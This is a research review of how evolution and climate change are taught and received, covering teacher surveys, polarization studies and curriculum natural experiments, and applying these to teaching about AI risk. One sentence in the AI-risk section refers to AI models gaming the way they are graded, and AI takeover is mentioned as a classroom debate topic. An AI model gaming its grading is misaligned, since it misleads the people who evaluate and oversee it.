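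He and Plutzer recommended a compulsory evolution course for trainees. The survey only partly supports this, because trainees who reject evolution tend not to choose the course. The National Center for Science Education's *What's effective and ineffective in preparing high school biology educators* reports that teachers who had taken certain classes in teaching methods taught evolution less effectively, but the researchers could not tell whether the classes had made them worse or had attracted weaker teachers. An Italian trial of teacher training, discussed later with other classroom trials, tests the effect of training more directly.

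Official rules seemed to matter less than the individual teacher. Berkman, Pacheco and Plutzer (2008), in *Evolution and Creationism in America's Classrooms*, calculated that differences between states, including their curriculum standards, could explain at most 11% of the variation in the time teachers spent on evolution. The 16% of biology teachers who believed that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years spent 9.6 hours on evolution, compared with 14.7 hours for the others.

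### What had changed by 2019

Plutzer, Branch and Reid repeated the biology survey in 2019 with a new sample of about 750 teachers (*Teaching evolution in U.S. public schools*, 2020). They dropped the old classification because its middle group was too mixed, and sorted both years' answers into four groups like those of the climate survey. The 60% figure therefore has no 2019 equivalent.

| What teachers said they emphasized | Evolution, 2007 | Evolution, 2019 | Climate change, 2014–15 |
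|---|---|---|---|
| The scientific consensus only | 51% | 67% | 54% |
| Both (mixed messages) | 23% | 12% | 31% |
| Neither | 18% | 15% | 5% |
| The unscientific alternative only | 9% | 6% | 10% |

The improvement in how teachers presented evolution itself appears well supported. The share of teachers who strongly agreed that they emphasize the consensus on evolution rose from 30% to 47%, and the average time spent on human evolution rose from 4.1 to 7.7 hours. Fewer teachers spent any class time on creationism.

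The fall in mixed messages is less certain. The groups in the table imply that the share of teachers giving creationism some scientific credit fell from about 32% in 2007 to 18% in 2019. But elsewhere in the paper, the share agreeing with at least one of two statements that gave creationism such credit is 21% in 2007 and 18% in 2019, which is not a statistically significant difference. The two figures for 2007 are hard to reconcile, and the real fall may be much smaller than the table implies.

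Plutzer, Branch and Reid attributed part of the improvement to the Next Generation Science Standards, a shared curriculum framework in which evolution is central. The share of teachers sending mixed messages fell from 27% to 12% in states that adopted the standards, and from 20% to 13% in states whose standards had a different basis. The two groups ended with almost the same share, so the larger fall in the adopting states mostly reflects their higher starting point. There is stronger evidence that the standards affected class time, because teachers in the adopting states spent more hours on evolution.

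Teachers who had already been working in 2007 were as likely as newcomers to teach evolution as settled. That suggests experienced teachers can change how they teach, although some of the most reluctant may have retired since. Only 12% of the teachers who still sent mixed messages held the creationist view of human origins, compared with 60% of those who taught creationism alone.

Climate teaching changed less consistently. The National Center for Science Education's *Climate change education in U.S. middle schools* summarizes a 2024 comparison of surveys from 2014 and 2019. The share of middle-school science teachers who did not teach recent warming fell from 30% to 24%, and those who taught it spent 6.5 hours on it, up from 4.4. More of them emphasized the scientific consensus, but the share who gave time to doubts about human causes also rose, from 35% to 43%. A widespread belief that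 fairness means hearing both sides could explain both increases, which ignorance of the science cannot easily do.

Later surveys have asked more about training than about what teachers say in class. In a national survey of 538 teachers from December 2022, three-quarters had never had any training in how to teach climate change (Will and Prothero, 2023, *Students Want Climate Change Education. Most Teachers Don't Get Enough Training*). In England, 81% of 870 teachers said they included climate change and sustainability in their lessons at least sometimes, according to *Responding to the environmental emergency through education*. The researchers described these teachers as "climate change engaged", so the figure probably overstates how common such lessons are.

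### What pupils took away

All these surveys rely on teachers' own reports of what they teach. Biology teachers who know that the courts have ruled against teaching creationism may be reluctant to admit that they teach it, even anonymously, so any reported decline could partly reflect less candid answers. Questionnaires also don't capture tone, and two teachers who both "discuss the controversy" may leave their classes with opposite impressions.

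Students' memories can differ sharply from teachers' accounts. *Measure, Then Show* cites a survey of 8,310 students in introductory college science courses in 2002 and 2003. Only 5.2% recalled evolution as a central theme of their school biology. In the 2007 survey, 62% of biology teachers said evolution was the unifying theme of their course. The surveys covered different people and years, and students forget things, but the gap is very large.

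In *How Climate Change Beliefs among U.S. Teachers Do and Do Not Translate*, Stevenson, Peterson and Bradshaw (2016) surveyed 24 middle-school science teachers in North Carolina and 369 of their students. They found no relationship between whether a teacher believed that humans cause warming and what the students believed. Students' knowledge of climate change was one of the best predictors of their beliefs. The study was a weak test of the teacher's influence, though, because only 12% of the students, about 44, had a teacher who believed that humans cause warming.

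Prothero (2025) reported in *Nearly Half of Teens Can't Identify What Causes Climate Change* that only a little more than half of American teenagers could identify emissions from human activity as the biggest contributor to climate change. Almost all of them had probably come across the subject at school. The lessons may still have helped, since nobody knows what the same teenagers would have answered without them.

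### Are teachers ready to teach about AI?

Recent polls show that American teachers are thinking about AI. Education Week (2025), introducing a survey of 559 educators that summer, wrote that AI seemed to dominate nearly every discussion in schools, and that some people thought it could end education as we know it. EdChoice's *Teachers and K-12 Education* (2025), a national poll, found teachers concerned about AI and about political pressure. But a teacher who worries about what AI will do to schools may be unable to explain why some researchers fear losing control of it.

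Plutzer and his colleagues asked a representative sample of teachers what they tell pupils about climate change and what they think experts believe about it. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done the same for AI risk. There also seem to be no national figures on how many teachers have had training in AI risk, as distinct from the use of AI tools, or feel confident teaching it.

The older surveys give some idea of what to expect when schools teach AI risk. Many climate teachers had trained before the scientific consensus was firm, and most of today's teachers trained before current AI systems existed. Political pressure may affect teaching about AI risk more than it affected teaching about climate. Aldis, a research assistant at EdChoice, which campaigns for school choice, wrote in Newsday that about 40% of teachers polled in September 2025 had changed what they teach or discuss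 because of political pressure. That question covered every subject, so the figure is not comparable with Plutzer's 4.4%.

A survey on AI risk could not copy the climate questions and would have to ask about each claim separately. A teacher would be right to present both sides on how likely an AI takeover is, but presenting both sides on whether AI models have gamed the way they are graded would send students a mixed message.

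## Population surveys: whether education widens political and religious divides

Even clear teaching might not persuade people to accept contested science. American adults who know more science are more politically divided over climate change than those who know less. If lessons cause that pattern, a teacher who explains the evidence well could widen the political divide in the classroom.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, started the debate by testing the common explanation that the public is apathetic about climate change because people know too little science to see the danger. They asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants also answered basic science questions (such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms) and 14 mathematical word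 problems. People with higher scores were slightly less worried about climate change, when they should have been more worried if ignorance explained the apathy.

Kahan's team then sorted people by their values. "Hierarchical individualists" tie authority to social rank and dislike collective interference with people's choices, while "egalitarian communitarians" want less rigid ranks and more collective care. The first group rated the risk at 3.15 on average and the second at 7.4. Concern rose slightly with test scores among the egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap was widest among the highest scorers. The gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

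These correlations are so small that test scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in concern within each group. The study is much stronger evidence that knowledge does not close the gap than that knowledge widens it.

### How researchers detect a widening gap

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, checked whether the pattern held for other subjects. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of a representative sample of American adults, and took answers from 2006 and 2010. Their method was regression, which fits an equation that predicts a person's belief from several characteristics at once. A simple version, in which every number is invented, looks like this:

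acceptance = 70 + 3 × education − 20 × conservatism + k × (education × conservatism)

Acceptance is a score out of 100, education is years of college, and conservatism is 0 for a liberal and 1 for a conservative. The last part, the interaction term, is always zero for liberals, so k changes the relationship between education and acceptance only among conservatives. The table compares people with no college and people with four years, again with invented numbers.

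| k | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 70 → 82 | 50 → 66 | 20 → 16 |
| −1 | 70 → 82 | 50 → 58 | 20 → 24 |
| −5 | 70 → 82 | 50 → 42 | 20 → 40 |

When k is negative, the gap is wider among educated people, but educated conservatives may accept the claim either more or less than other conservatives do. When k is −1, they accept it more, though the difference is smaller than among liberals. When k is −5, they accept it less. A teacher would be fairly pleased with the first result and alarmed by the second, but researchers describe both as greater polarization.

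Drummond and Fischhoff estimated terms like k for six issues. They measured education in three ways: a person's highest qualification, whether the person had taken science at both school and college, and their score on a science quiz. Because they ran many tests, they discussed only results that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

| Issue | Beliefs differ by politics | Beliefs differ by religion | Political gap is wider among people with more |
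|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes | Qualifications, science courses, quiz score |
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes | Qualifications, science courses, quiz score |
| Big Bang | Yes | Yes | Qualifications, science courses |
| Climate change | Yes | No | Science courses, quiz score |
| Nanotechnology | No | Yes | None of these |
| Genetically modified food | No | No | None of these |

The religious gap on evolution was also wider among people with more qualifications or more science courses. Yet people with higher quiz scores were more likely to accept evolution overall, even though the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among them.

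The climate result is the weakest of the four that showed a widening political gap. It is based on 141 people, compared with 2,058 for evolution, and general education made no significant difference to the gap. The survey also asked people how much climate change concerned them, assuming it was happening, a question poorly suited to those who think it isn't. Scores on a separate quiz about the polar regions, the survey's closest equivalent to a test of climate knowledge, were unrelated to the size of the gap.

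### Why knowledge might go with division

Kahan and his colleagues attributed their result to identity-protective cognition, the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a group. An ordinary person's opinion about warming has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can have a large effect on friendships. In their example, coworkers might shun an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about emissions, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Each is better off believing what the people around them believe. A person who reasons well is also better at finding evidence for the group's position and explaining away the rest. This helps the individual but harms society, because it slows agreement on facts that everyone needs.

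Drummond and Fischhoff called this account provisional and said it needed experimental support. The survey data fit several other explanations equally well. They suggested that education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge, which would push them towards more extreme answers. They cited earlier work that found wider gaps among people who merely believed they knew a lot. They also speculated that educated people are more likely to know which side their party or church has taken. That would explain why education made no difference on genetically modified food, where neither had taken a well-known side.

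News habits offer another explanation. *Overcoming skepticism with education* (Stevenson, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) discusses a 2011 study of education and climate opinion by the sociologist Lawrence Hamilton. He pointed to websites and cable channels that let educated people easily find information that suits their views.

If clever people use their reasoning mainly to defend their group, lessons in critical thinking could widen these divides. If the problem is overconfidence, teaching students to judge how much they know would help. *Contested science* offers some support for the overconfidence explanation. The study measured people's beliefs before and after giving them evidence about climate change or nanotechnology. People with better insight into their own reading of the evidence were less likely to move further in the direction they already leaned. Only 12% of participants moved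 further in that direction on climate change, and 9% on nanotechnology.

### Evidence that science knowledge helps

Most of this research concerned a few famous disputes. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres) covered 17 issues, including vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and genetically modified food. The researchers chose topics that a separate group had rated as politically divisive, then surveyed two American samples of 691 and 1,018 people.

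On most of the 17 topics, Democrats and Republicans gave very similar answers. Basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of whether people accepted the scientific position. Its correlation with overall acceptance was about 0.36 in both samples, compared with about −0.15 for conservatism. To measure how well people think, the researchers also combined a test of reflective thinking, a scale of open-mindedness and a measure of how readily people found profundity in random sentences. If identity-protective cognition were at work, they expected better thinkers to be closer to the scientific position among Democrats but further from it among Republicans. Across the 68 combinations of topic, party and sample, better thinkers were closer to the scientific position in 40 and further from it in only six.

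No topic showed the reversal in the first sample, but three did in the second: global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. On global warming, the correlation between thinking skill and acceptance was 0.40 among Democrats and −0.16 among Republicans. Global warming and evolution are the contested subjects that schools have most experience teaching, so the results are less reassuring for biology and climate teachers than the overall pattern implies.

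The same is true of the finding about knowledge. Acceptance of global warming correlated with basic science knowledge at 0.05 in one sample and 0.15 in the other, and with party at −0.45 and −0.27. Religiosity predicted acceptance of evolution more strongly than knowledge did in both samples. Pennycook and his colleagues showed that these topics are exceptions, but not that knowledge outweighs identity on them. Some of their other items, such as one on sexism and the gender pay gap, have a less obvious scientific answer than evolution does.

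A reversal is also a demanding test. If better thinking pulls everyone towards the evidence while loyalty pulls Republicans the other way, the two forces could cancel out, and thinking skill would make no difference among Republicans. In the first sample, it made almost no difference among Republicans on global warming. Pennycook and colleagues accept that opposing forces may be at work in cases like this, but they do not count such cases as evidence that reasoning makes bias worse.

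They also ran two experiments on climate change, with 808 and 911 participants in the analysis. Everyone rated six arguments, three for human-caused warming or its dangers and three against. Half were told to view the arguments "through a political lens". This instruction polarized the less reflective people more, a result that was uncertain in the first experiment and clear in the second. If good reasoners use their skill to defend their side, it should have polarized the more reflective people more. But in both experiments the more reflective people were further apart to begin with, as Kahan would predict. They may already have been reading the arguments politically, in which case the instruction would have changed little for them.

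### Adolescents and other countries

The strongest reason for optimism about schools comes from research on younger people. In spring 2013, Stevenson and colleagues surveyed 378 middle-school pupils, most aged 11 to 14, in 24 classes in coastal North Carolina. They measured the pupils' values with scales like Kahan's and asked them 17 questions about climate change itself.

Among pupils who knew little about climate change, individualists scored 55% of the maximum on a scale measuring acceptance of human-caused warming, and communitarians scored 79%. Among those who knew a lot, individualists scored 79% and communitarians 89%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The gap may have narrowed partly because communitarians who knew little already scored 79%, which left little room for a higher score. But individualists who knew a lot were also much more accepting than those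 who knew little, the opposite of what Kahan found among adults.

Stevenson's team offered two explanations. Teenagers' worldviews are still forming, so knowledge may influence them more. Alternatively, the results may differ because the pupils answered questions about climate change, whereas Kahan's adults answered questions about electrons and antibiotics. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because the pupils differed from Kahan's adults in both their age and the questions they answered.

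A reviewer for the Cultural Cognition Project (2014), Kahan's research group, liked the paper and agreed that climate education could reduce polarization, but raised a more serious problem, doubting that the quiz measured knowledge. People who feel that something is dangerous tend to believe bad things about it, whether or not they have learned them. A pupil who worries about warming may therefore agree with every statement about its harmful effects and get most of them right. In that case the quiz partly measures acceptance, so we would expect quiz scores and acceptance to correlate.

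The pattern among adults is also less universal than it first looked. In *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs*, Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed (2020) compared countries at different levels of development, measured by an index of income, education and life expectancy. Czarnek's summary of the work, *Education, political ideology, and climate change beliefs around the world*, reported that in the vast majority of countries, more educated people were more likely to accept and care about climate change. The relationship was particularly strong in countries at low and middling levels of development.

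In highly developed countries, the link between education and acceptance of climate change was weaker on the political right than on the left (the k = −1 row of the invented table). According to PsyPost's *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker* (2020), only a few of these countries, including the United States, showed the stronger pattern, in which right-wingers with more education accept climate change less. The researchers told Science in Poland, in *Education and political views*, that this pattern is "very rare and mainly confined to the American context". They found that political views made little difference in Poland in 2016. So if education does polarize American adults on climate change, the cause is probably something about American politics, and schools elsewhere have less reason to expect the same effect.

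### Why these correlations do not show that lessons polarize

These surveys measure education by the qualifications people have gained over their lives or by a general science score, and many of the adults surveyed never had a lesson on climate change. A fifty-year-old who answered the General Social Survey in 2010 would have finished high school in the late 1970s, long before scientists reached a consensus on human-caused warming. Being taught about that consensus in school therefore cannot explain why such a person became a well-informed sceptic.

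Adults also choose how much education to get, which creates a selection effect. Conservatives with science degrees may differ from other conservatives in income, industry and how closely they follow politics. People who follow politics closely hear their party's position on warming more often, and may also pick up enough science to do well on a quiz. Schooling would then not be the cause of a wider gap among high scorers. Even if education does cause the gap, it could do so through the jobs and friends that come with a degree.

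In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark also object that hardly anyone in the general public can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet. The surveys therefore mostly compare people who all know nothing about the mechanism, and cannot show what happens when people learn it. Ranney and Clark found no polarization in their own studies.

Drummond and Fischhoff left open whether education causes polarization. Later studies of curriculum reforms and classroom trials test this more directly.

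### How views of AI risk divide in 2026

Americans in both parties are worried about AI, but Democrats are more worried. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC polling centre, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The gap was similar in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

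Democrats and Republicans nearly agree on some questions about AI. Labow reported that similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. But when the poll asked about Donald Trump's handling of AI policy, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved.

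People are more divided over how to respond to the danger from AI than over whether it exists. In a Politico poll that Goddard (2026) summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead over countries such as China.

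Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties were almost tied, and 39% of adults trusted neither. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought both Trump's administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

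Concern about AI is growing, but it is unclear whether the gap between the parties is growing too. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported rising concern among young adults, and *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reported that Americans had become more worried about AI's effect on the environment over the past year. Measuring a change in the party gap would require asking the same question on at least two dates and publishing the answers by party each time, which no 2026 poll appears to have done. No published figures seem to show whether views of AI risk differ by religion or education, or whether the party gap is wider among graduates.

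The present gap between the parties may partly reflect who is in power. Democrats might say AI is moving too fast because they distrust the administration overseeing it, and the parties could swap positions under a Democratic president. A stable identity, like the one many Americans have formed around climate change, would persist under a president of either party.

### Teaching before the sides are fixed

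Drummond and Fischhoff found that divides over genetically modified food and nanotechnology were no wider among more educated people. Neither controversy had become part of wider political and religious conflicts. If education goes with wider divides only after a subject has become tied to people's identity, the best time to teach it is before that happens, when pupils can weigh an argument without knowing which answer their side is supposed to give. The question of human control over AI has probably not reached that point, but AI regulation and competition with China are already closer to it.

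This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has tested it. Drummond and Fischhoff compared different issues rather than following one as it became political. An early lesson may not protect pupils for long if politicians take firm sides a year later, but it would still give them some understanding of the subject that did not come from a campaign.

How a school teaches AI risk could affect whether views on it become a marker of group identity. Kahan and colleagues argued that individualists resist environmental warnings because they expect them to justify restrictions on business. A lesson that moves straight from the danger of losing control of AI to the case for a pause would give individualists the same reason to resist. Teachers can keep the forecast separate from the policy, as they should anyway when both questions are open. Kahan's team also recommended using communicators from different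 cultural backgrounds. For AI risk, a class could read one conservative and one liberal who fear loss of control, and one of each who think the fear is exaggerated.

Polarization also means something different for AI risk than for climate change. If the gap on the cause of warming grows, one group is moving away from the evidence, or at least accepting it more slowly than the other. Pupils who study the arguments about an AI takeover may reasonably disagree more about its likelihood than they did before. But it would be a bad sign if their parents' politics predicted their answers better after the course than before it.

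## Natural experiments: how curriculum reforms changed adult beliefs and careers

People can choose how much education to get, but not when their state changes its biology curriculum. When a state adds evolution to its science standards, pupils who start high school that autumn study under different standards from those who started a year earlier, although both groups come from the same towns and similar families. The economist Benjamin Arold used such reforms to estimate how teaching evolution affects people years after they leave school.

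Arold published the study in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in November 2024. The figures here come from the September 2022 working paper, which has the same main conclusions.

### Why the year of a reform is close to random

A state's science standards list what pupils in its public schools should know in each grade. To measure how well the standards covered evolution, Arold used scores that other researchers had given the states in 2000 and 2009. The scores ran from 0, for standards that left evolution out or treated it in a creationist way, to 1, for very full coverage that included human evolution and the history of the earth and the universe. Between those years, 22 states (counting Washington, D.C.) expanded their coverage and 15 reduced it. Kansas rose from 0 to 0.96 and Florida from 0.16 to 0.91, while Connecticut fell from 1 to 0.59 and Texas from 0.64 to 0.46.

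A state that adds evolution to its standards has probably become friendlier to it, so its young people might have come to accept evolution anyway. Arold argues only that the exact year of a reform is close to random. State boards of education vote on the standards. Governors appoint the members in some states and voters elect them in others, for terms of up to nine years. Even a board with a new majority may need months or years for drafting and hearings.

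Florida's board approved its new standards by 4 to 3 in February 2008, after a last-minute change from "evolution" to "the scientific theory of evolution" won a majority. The Texas board twice rejected wording that invited doubts about evolution, by 8 to 7 each time. In 2009 it then passed a subtler version that also dropped a statement that the universe is about 14 billion years old, by 13 to 2. One member's vote could have changed the outcome in Florida or in either of the first two Texas votes. Both states had Republican governors throughout, so neither reform followed a change in the governor's party.

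### From two year groups to an estimate

The method is easiest to see with two states and invented numbers for the share of adults who accept evolution.

| | Started high school just before the reform | Started just after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that expands coverage | 50% | 58% | +8 |
| State that changes nothing | 60% | 63% | +3 |

Acceptance is lower in the first state, perhaps because more people there are religious. Researchers remove that difference with a state fixed effect, which gives each state its own baseline so that it is compared with itself. But acceptance also rose by 3 points where the standards stayed the same, so some of the first state's 8-point rise probably reflects a national change. A cohort fixed effect removes that change by giving each year group its own baseline. Researchers attribute the remaining 5 points to the reform. If the first state's score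 rose from 0.25 to 0.75, half the scale, the estimated effect of moving from 0 to 1 would be 10 points.

Arold made this comparison for all the states at once, using an equation of this form:

outcome = β × evolution score + state baseline + cohort baseline + survey-year baseline + personal characteristics + error

The number β is the effect of moving from no coverage to comprehensive coverage. The personal characteristics include race and, for adult beliefs, the religion someone grew up in.

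Events that affect neighbouring year groups alike do little to bias the comparison. A church scandal in Florida in 2008, for example, would have affected pupils who had just started high school in much the same way as pupils a year ahead. A gradual change in a state's attitudes is more worrying, because it would make each year group a little more accepting of evolution than the one before, with or without a reform. Arold therefore reran the analysis, allowing each state its own trend. The estimates mostly held and some grew, but they became less certain.

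### Knowledge, belief and jobs

Arold linked the scores to three national datasets: a 12th-grade science test, the General Social Survey and the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The last column of the table gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the standard errors in the working paper.

| Outcome | People | Average | Effect of moving from 0 to 1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution questions answered correctly | 15,520 | 32% | +5.8 points | 2.1 to 9.5 |
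| Adults who accept human evolution | 1,801 | 58% | +33.3 points | 12 to 54 |
| Adults who work in life sciences | 6.5 million | 0.15% | +0.035 points | 0.008 to 0.062 |

The belief question asked whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Pupils may give an examiner the expected answer without accepting it, but adults who answer a survey years later gain nothing by agreeing. The second result therefore suggests that the lessons changed what people accept as well as what they can recite.

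Economists compare effects like this with a persuasion rate, the share of people who could have changed their minds and did. Someone who already accepts evolution cannot be persuaded of it, so the calculation divides the effect by the share who don't accept it. In the survey, 42% of people did not:

33.3 ÷ 42 = 0.79, or 79%

Arold compares this 79% persuasion rate with rates for news media in earlier studies, which ran from about 3% to 65%. But the 79% is based on the 42% of the whole sample who didn't accept evolution, and most people in the sample had learned some evolution at school. Ideally, the calculation would use the share of non-believers among people whose state standards scored 0. The average score in the sample was 0.63, so if the effect is the same across the scale, acceptance at a score of 0 would be about 37% (58 minus 0.63 × 33.3). That leaves 63% to persuade and gives a rate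 of 53%, which is still very high for a school subject but much less surprising than 79%.

The effect on jobs is small in absolute terms but large in relative terms. About 150 of every 100,000 adults in the sample worked in life sciences, and comprehensive coverage of evolution would add 35, an increase of 23%. Arold (2022) rounded the effect to 0.04 percentage points, or 40 people, in *The Costs of Canceling Darwin*, a summary for the magazine Education Next. A school with 1,000 pupils in each year group would produce one extra life scientist about every three years. No teacher would notice this, and a researcher would need a sample of millions to detect it. Most of the increase was in biology, the subject in which schools teach evolution.

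Most states already covered evolution fairly well, so no real policy would move the whole country from 0 to 1. Arold calculated that if every state went from the average score to comprehensive coverage, acceptance would rise by about 12 points and the number of life scientists would rise by 8%, or about 12 people per 100,000.

### Faith, politics and the gap between groups

Some opponents of evolution teaching fear that it will make children lose their religion. Arold checked 13 measures of religion, including belief in God, prayer and churchgoing, and 17 political measures, from party identification to views on abortion. None changed significantly. The average effect on the religious measures was a fall of 2.9 points, with a range from a fall of 16 to a rise of 10. The study is therefore good evidence against a collapse of faith, but it could have missed a modest decline.

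Arold's results also suggest that the reforms narrowed the gap in acceptance of evolution between people raised as mainline Protestants and people raised without a religion. Comprehensive coverage increased acceptance by 44.6 points among those raised as mainline Protestants. The effect was significantly smaller among those raised without a religion, who were more accepting to begin with.

The estimate for people raised as evangelicals was 17.6 points, but only 171 people in the sample had an evangelical upbringing, too few to be confident about the size of the effect. If evangelicals do gain less than other Protestants, the reforms would have widened the gap between those two groups. The study compared people by race, family, area and religious upbringing but not by party, so it does not directly test political polarization. It does give some reason to doubt that lessons cause the divisions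 Kahan and his colleagues found among educated adults.

### How far to trust the numbers

If the reforms had coincided with something else that made young people keener on science, their knowledge of other science topics should have improved too. Arold tested nine such topics, including climate, energy and reproduction, and found no significant change in any of them. As another check, he shuffled the reform years among the reforming states 1,000 times. The effects on knowledge and belief estimated with the actual dates were larger than at least 95% of those from shuffled dates. The effect on jobs was larger than at least 90%, so the jobs result could more easily be due to chance.

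State standards do not bind private schools, so if Arold's account is right, reforms should have little effect on their pupils. Arold estimated an effect on their evolution knowledge of only 0.3 points. But the sample had just 3,160 private-school pupils, and the range around the estimate, about −12 to +12 points, also includes the 5.8 points found in public schools. The result therefore fits Arold's account but adds little support to it.

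The increase in life scientists came with a 0.042-point increase in physical scientists. This complicates the claim that evolution lessons caused the increase in life scientists. The scores covered the history of the earth and the universe, which could explain a link with physical science, but pupils did no better on test questions about either subject. Learning about evolution may make science in general more attractive, or something else may have been drawing young people in these states towards science.

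Arold also estimated the effects of cutting and expanding coverage separately. In states that cut coverage, knowledge, belief and life science employment all fell significantly. In states that expanded it, all three estimates were positive but none was significant. When Arold left out people whose state standards had the highest and lowest scores, the gains in knowledge and belief became significant, but the gain in employment did not. One would expect expansions to have clearer effects than cuts, since expansions averaged 0.36 points on the scale and cuts only 0.13.

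Timing may explain part of this puzzle. The three largest expansions came in 2007 and 2008, and the job data stop in 2017. Someone who entered a Florida high school in 2008 was about 23 by then, an age when many future biologists are still studying. For now, the evidence that removing evolution from standards reduces the number of life scientists is stronger than the evidence that adding it increases the number.

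The effect on belief is the most impressive result but also one of the least precise. It is estimated from 1,801 people, compared with more than six million for the effect on jobs. Without adjustments for personal characteristics, the estimate was 20.5 points and not statistically significant. If the timing of the reforms was close to random, the adjustments should have made less difference, although a difference this large could arise by chance in such a small sample.

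### Standards are not lessons

A state can change its science standards without changing what teachers teach. Berkman, Pacheco and Plutzer found that differences between states explained little of the variation in the time teachers spend on evolution. According to Berkman and colleagues, the science that teachers had studied at college mattered about as much as their personal beliefs about human origins. In *Science Standards, Science Achievement, and Attitudes About Evolution*, Belin and Kisida (2014) later found no relationship between the quality of a state's science standards and its pupils' achievement in science.

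Belin and Kisida's result is consistent with Arold's, since better coverage of evolution did not improve knowledge of other science topics in his study either. But it is a reason to ask how the standards affected what pupils were taught. In the 2007 Penn State survey of biology teachers, 88% agreed that they focus heavily on what pupils need to know to meet the standards. Arold found that, among teachers with similar training and beliefs in the same region, those in a state with a score of 1 were 33 percentage points more likely to spend at least five hours on evolution than those in a state with a score of 0. They were not significantly more likely to tell pupils that scientists agree about evolution. This comparison covers a single year, so other differences between the states could explain the results.

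Given these figures, the estimated effect on belief looks too large. If the standards had worked only by getting another third of teachers to spend at least five hours on evolution, a 33-point rise in acceptance among all pupils would have required almost every pupil in those extra classes to switch from rejecting evolution to accepting it. That is impossible, because some of them would have accepted it anyway. Standards also influence textbooks and state exams, and teachers who already spent five hours may have spent ten, so the extra classes need not explain the whole effect. Even so, the true effect is probably nearer to the bottom of the range, 12 points, than to the top. An increase of 12 points that lasts into adulthood would still be remarkable for part of one biology course.

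### What new politics textbooks did in China

Evolution lessons moved people towards a conclusion that the evidence supports, but governments can also use a curriculum to promote conclusions that suit them. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) found this in *Curriculum and Ideology*, a study of new politics textbooks in Chinese high schools. The Ministry of Education had said openly that education should give students "a correct worldview". Provinces introduced the books in different years between 2004 and 2010, and only for pupils starting high school, so the researchers could compare neighbouring year groups, much as Arold later did.

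The study surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who came from 29 provinces. Almost 95% identified the cover of the textbook expected from their home province and starting year, so there is little doubt about who had used which book. The new textbooks changed students' views in the ways the government had intended. Students who had used them trusted government officials more, thought bribery was less common, and saw China as more democratic, but were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets.

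Other parts of the reform failed. The textbooks were supposed to increase students' concern for the environment, but students became less concerned about it. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted. Students who had used the new books were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, but their political activity did not change significantly. They had few opportunities for political activity, as most were young and Beijing's last local election had been in 2011.

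The study has limits. Provinces adopted the books when they had trained enough teachers, so the timing was not random, and students at one of China's top universities are not typical of the country. The students may also have been guarded in their answers, although the researchers avoided exam-like questions and the pattern of answers did not suggest that students were repeating the official line.

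The students knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it put in their textbooks, and many could read other views online, but the textbooks still influenced them. Knowing that a source has an interest may therefore protect pupils less than one would hope. This matters for teaching AI risk, because the company that supplies a school's materials may have a stake in what pupils conclude. A curriculum could probably make pupils more confident that an AI takeover is coming, or that it isn't, depending on who wrote it.

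### The missing evidence on climate change

No study of climate lessons comparable to Arold's appears to have followed pupils into their choice of degree or job. Arold thought the findings might be relevant to teaching about climate change but left the question to future research.

Laws that make pupils stay at school longer provide another kind of natural experiment. Researchers can compare people born just early enough to leave under the old rule with people born slightly later, to see whether the second group worries more about the climate. This estimates the effect of extra schooling, not of climate lessons, because a pupil who stays another year also studies more mathematics and may get a better job and make different friends. Cantoni and colleagues make a similar point about an experiment in Kenya that gave some women access to more schooling. The experiment showed that schooling changed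 the women's political and social views, but not which lessons changed them.

Following up people who took an optional climate course would come closer to answering the question. But if a third of them later had environmental jobs, that could be entirely a selection effect, because some would have planned such a career before they enrolled. Asking them whether the course influenced their choice would not solve this problem, because they cannot know what career they would have had without it. A comparison group would help, and a lottery for places on an oversubscribed course would be better.

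A follow-up of a few hundred former students would have almost no chance of detecting an effect of climate lessons on careers, even if it were as large as the effect evolution lessons seem to have. An effect of 35 per 100,000 amounts to about 0.1 people in a group of 300. An intensive course for students who are already interested could have a much larger effect than a few hours of compulsory biology, but Arold's study doesn't estimate the effect of such a course.

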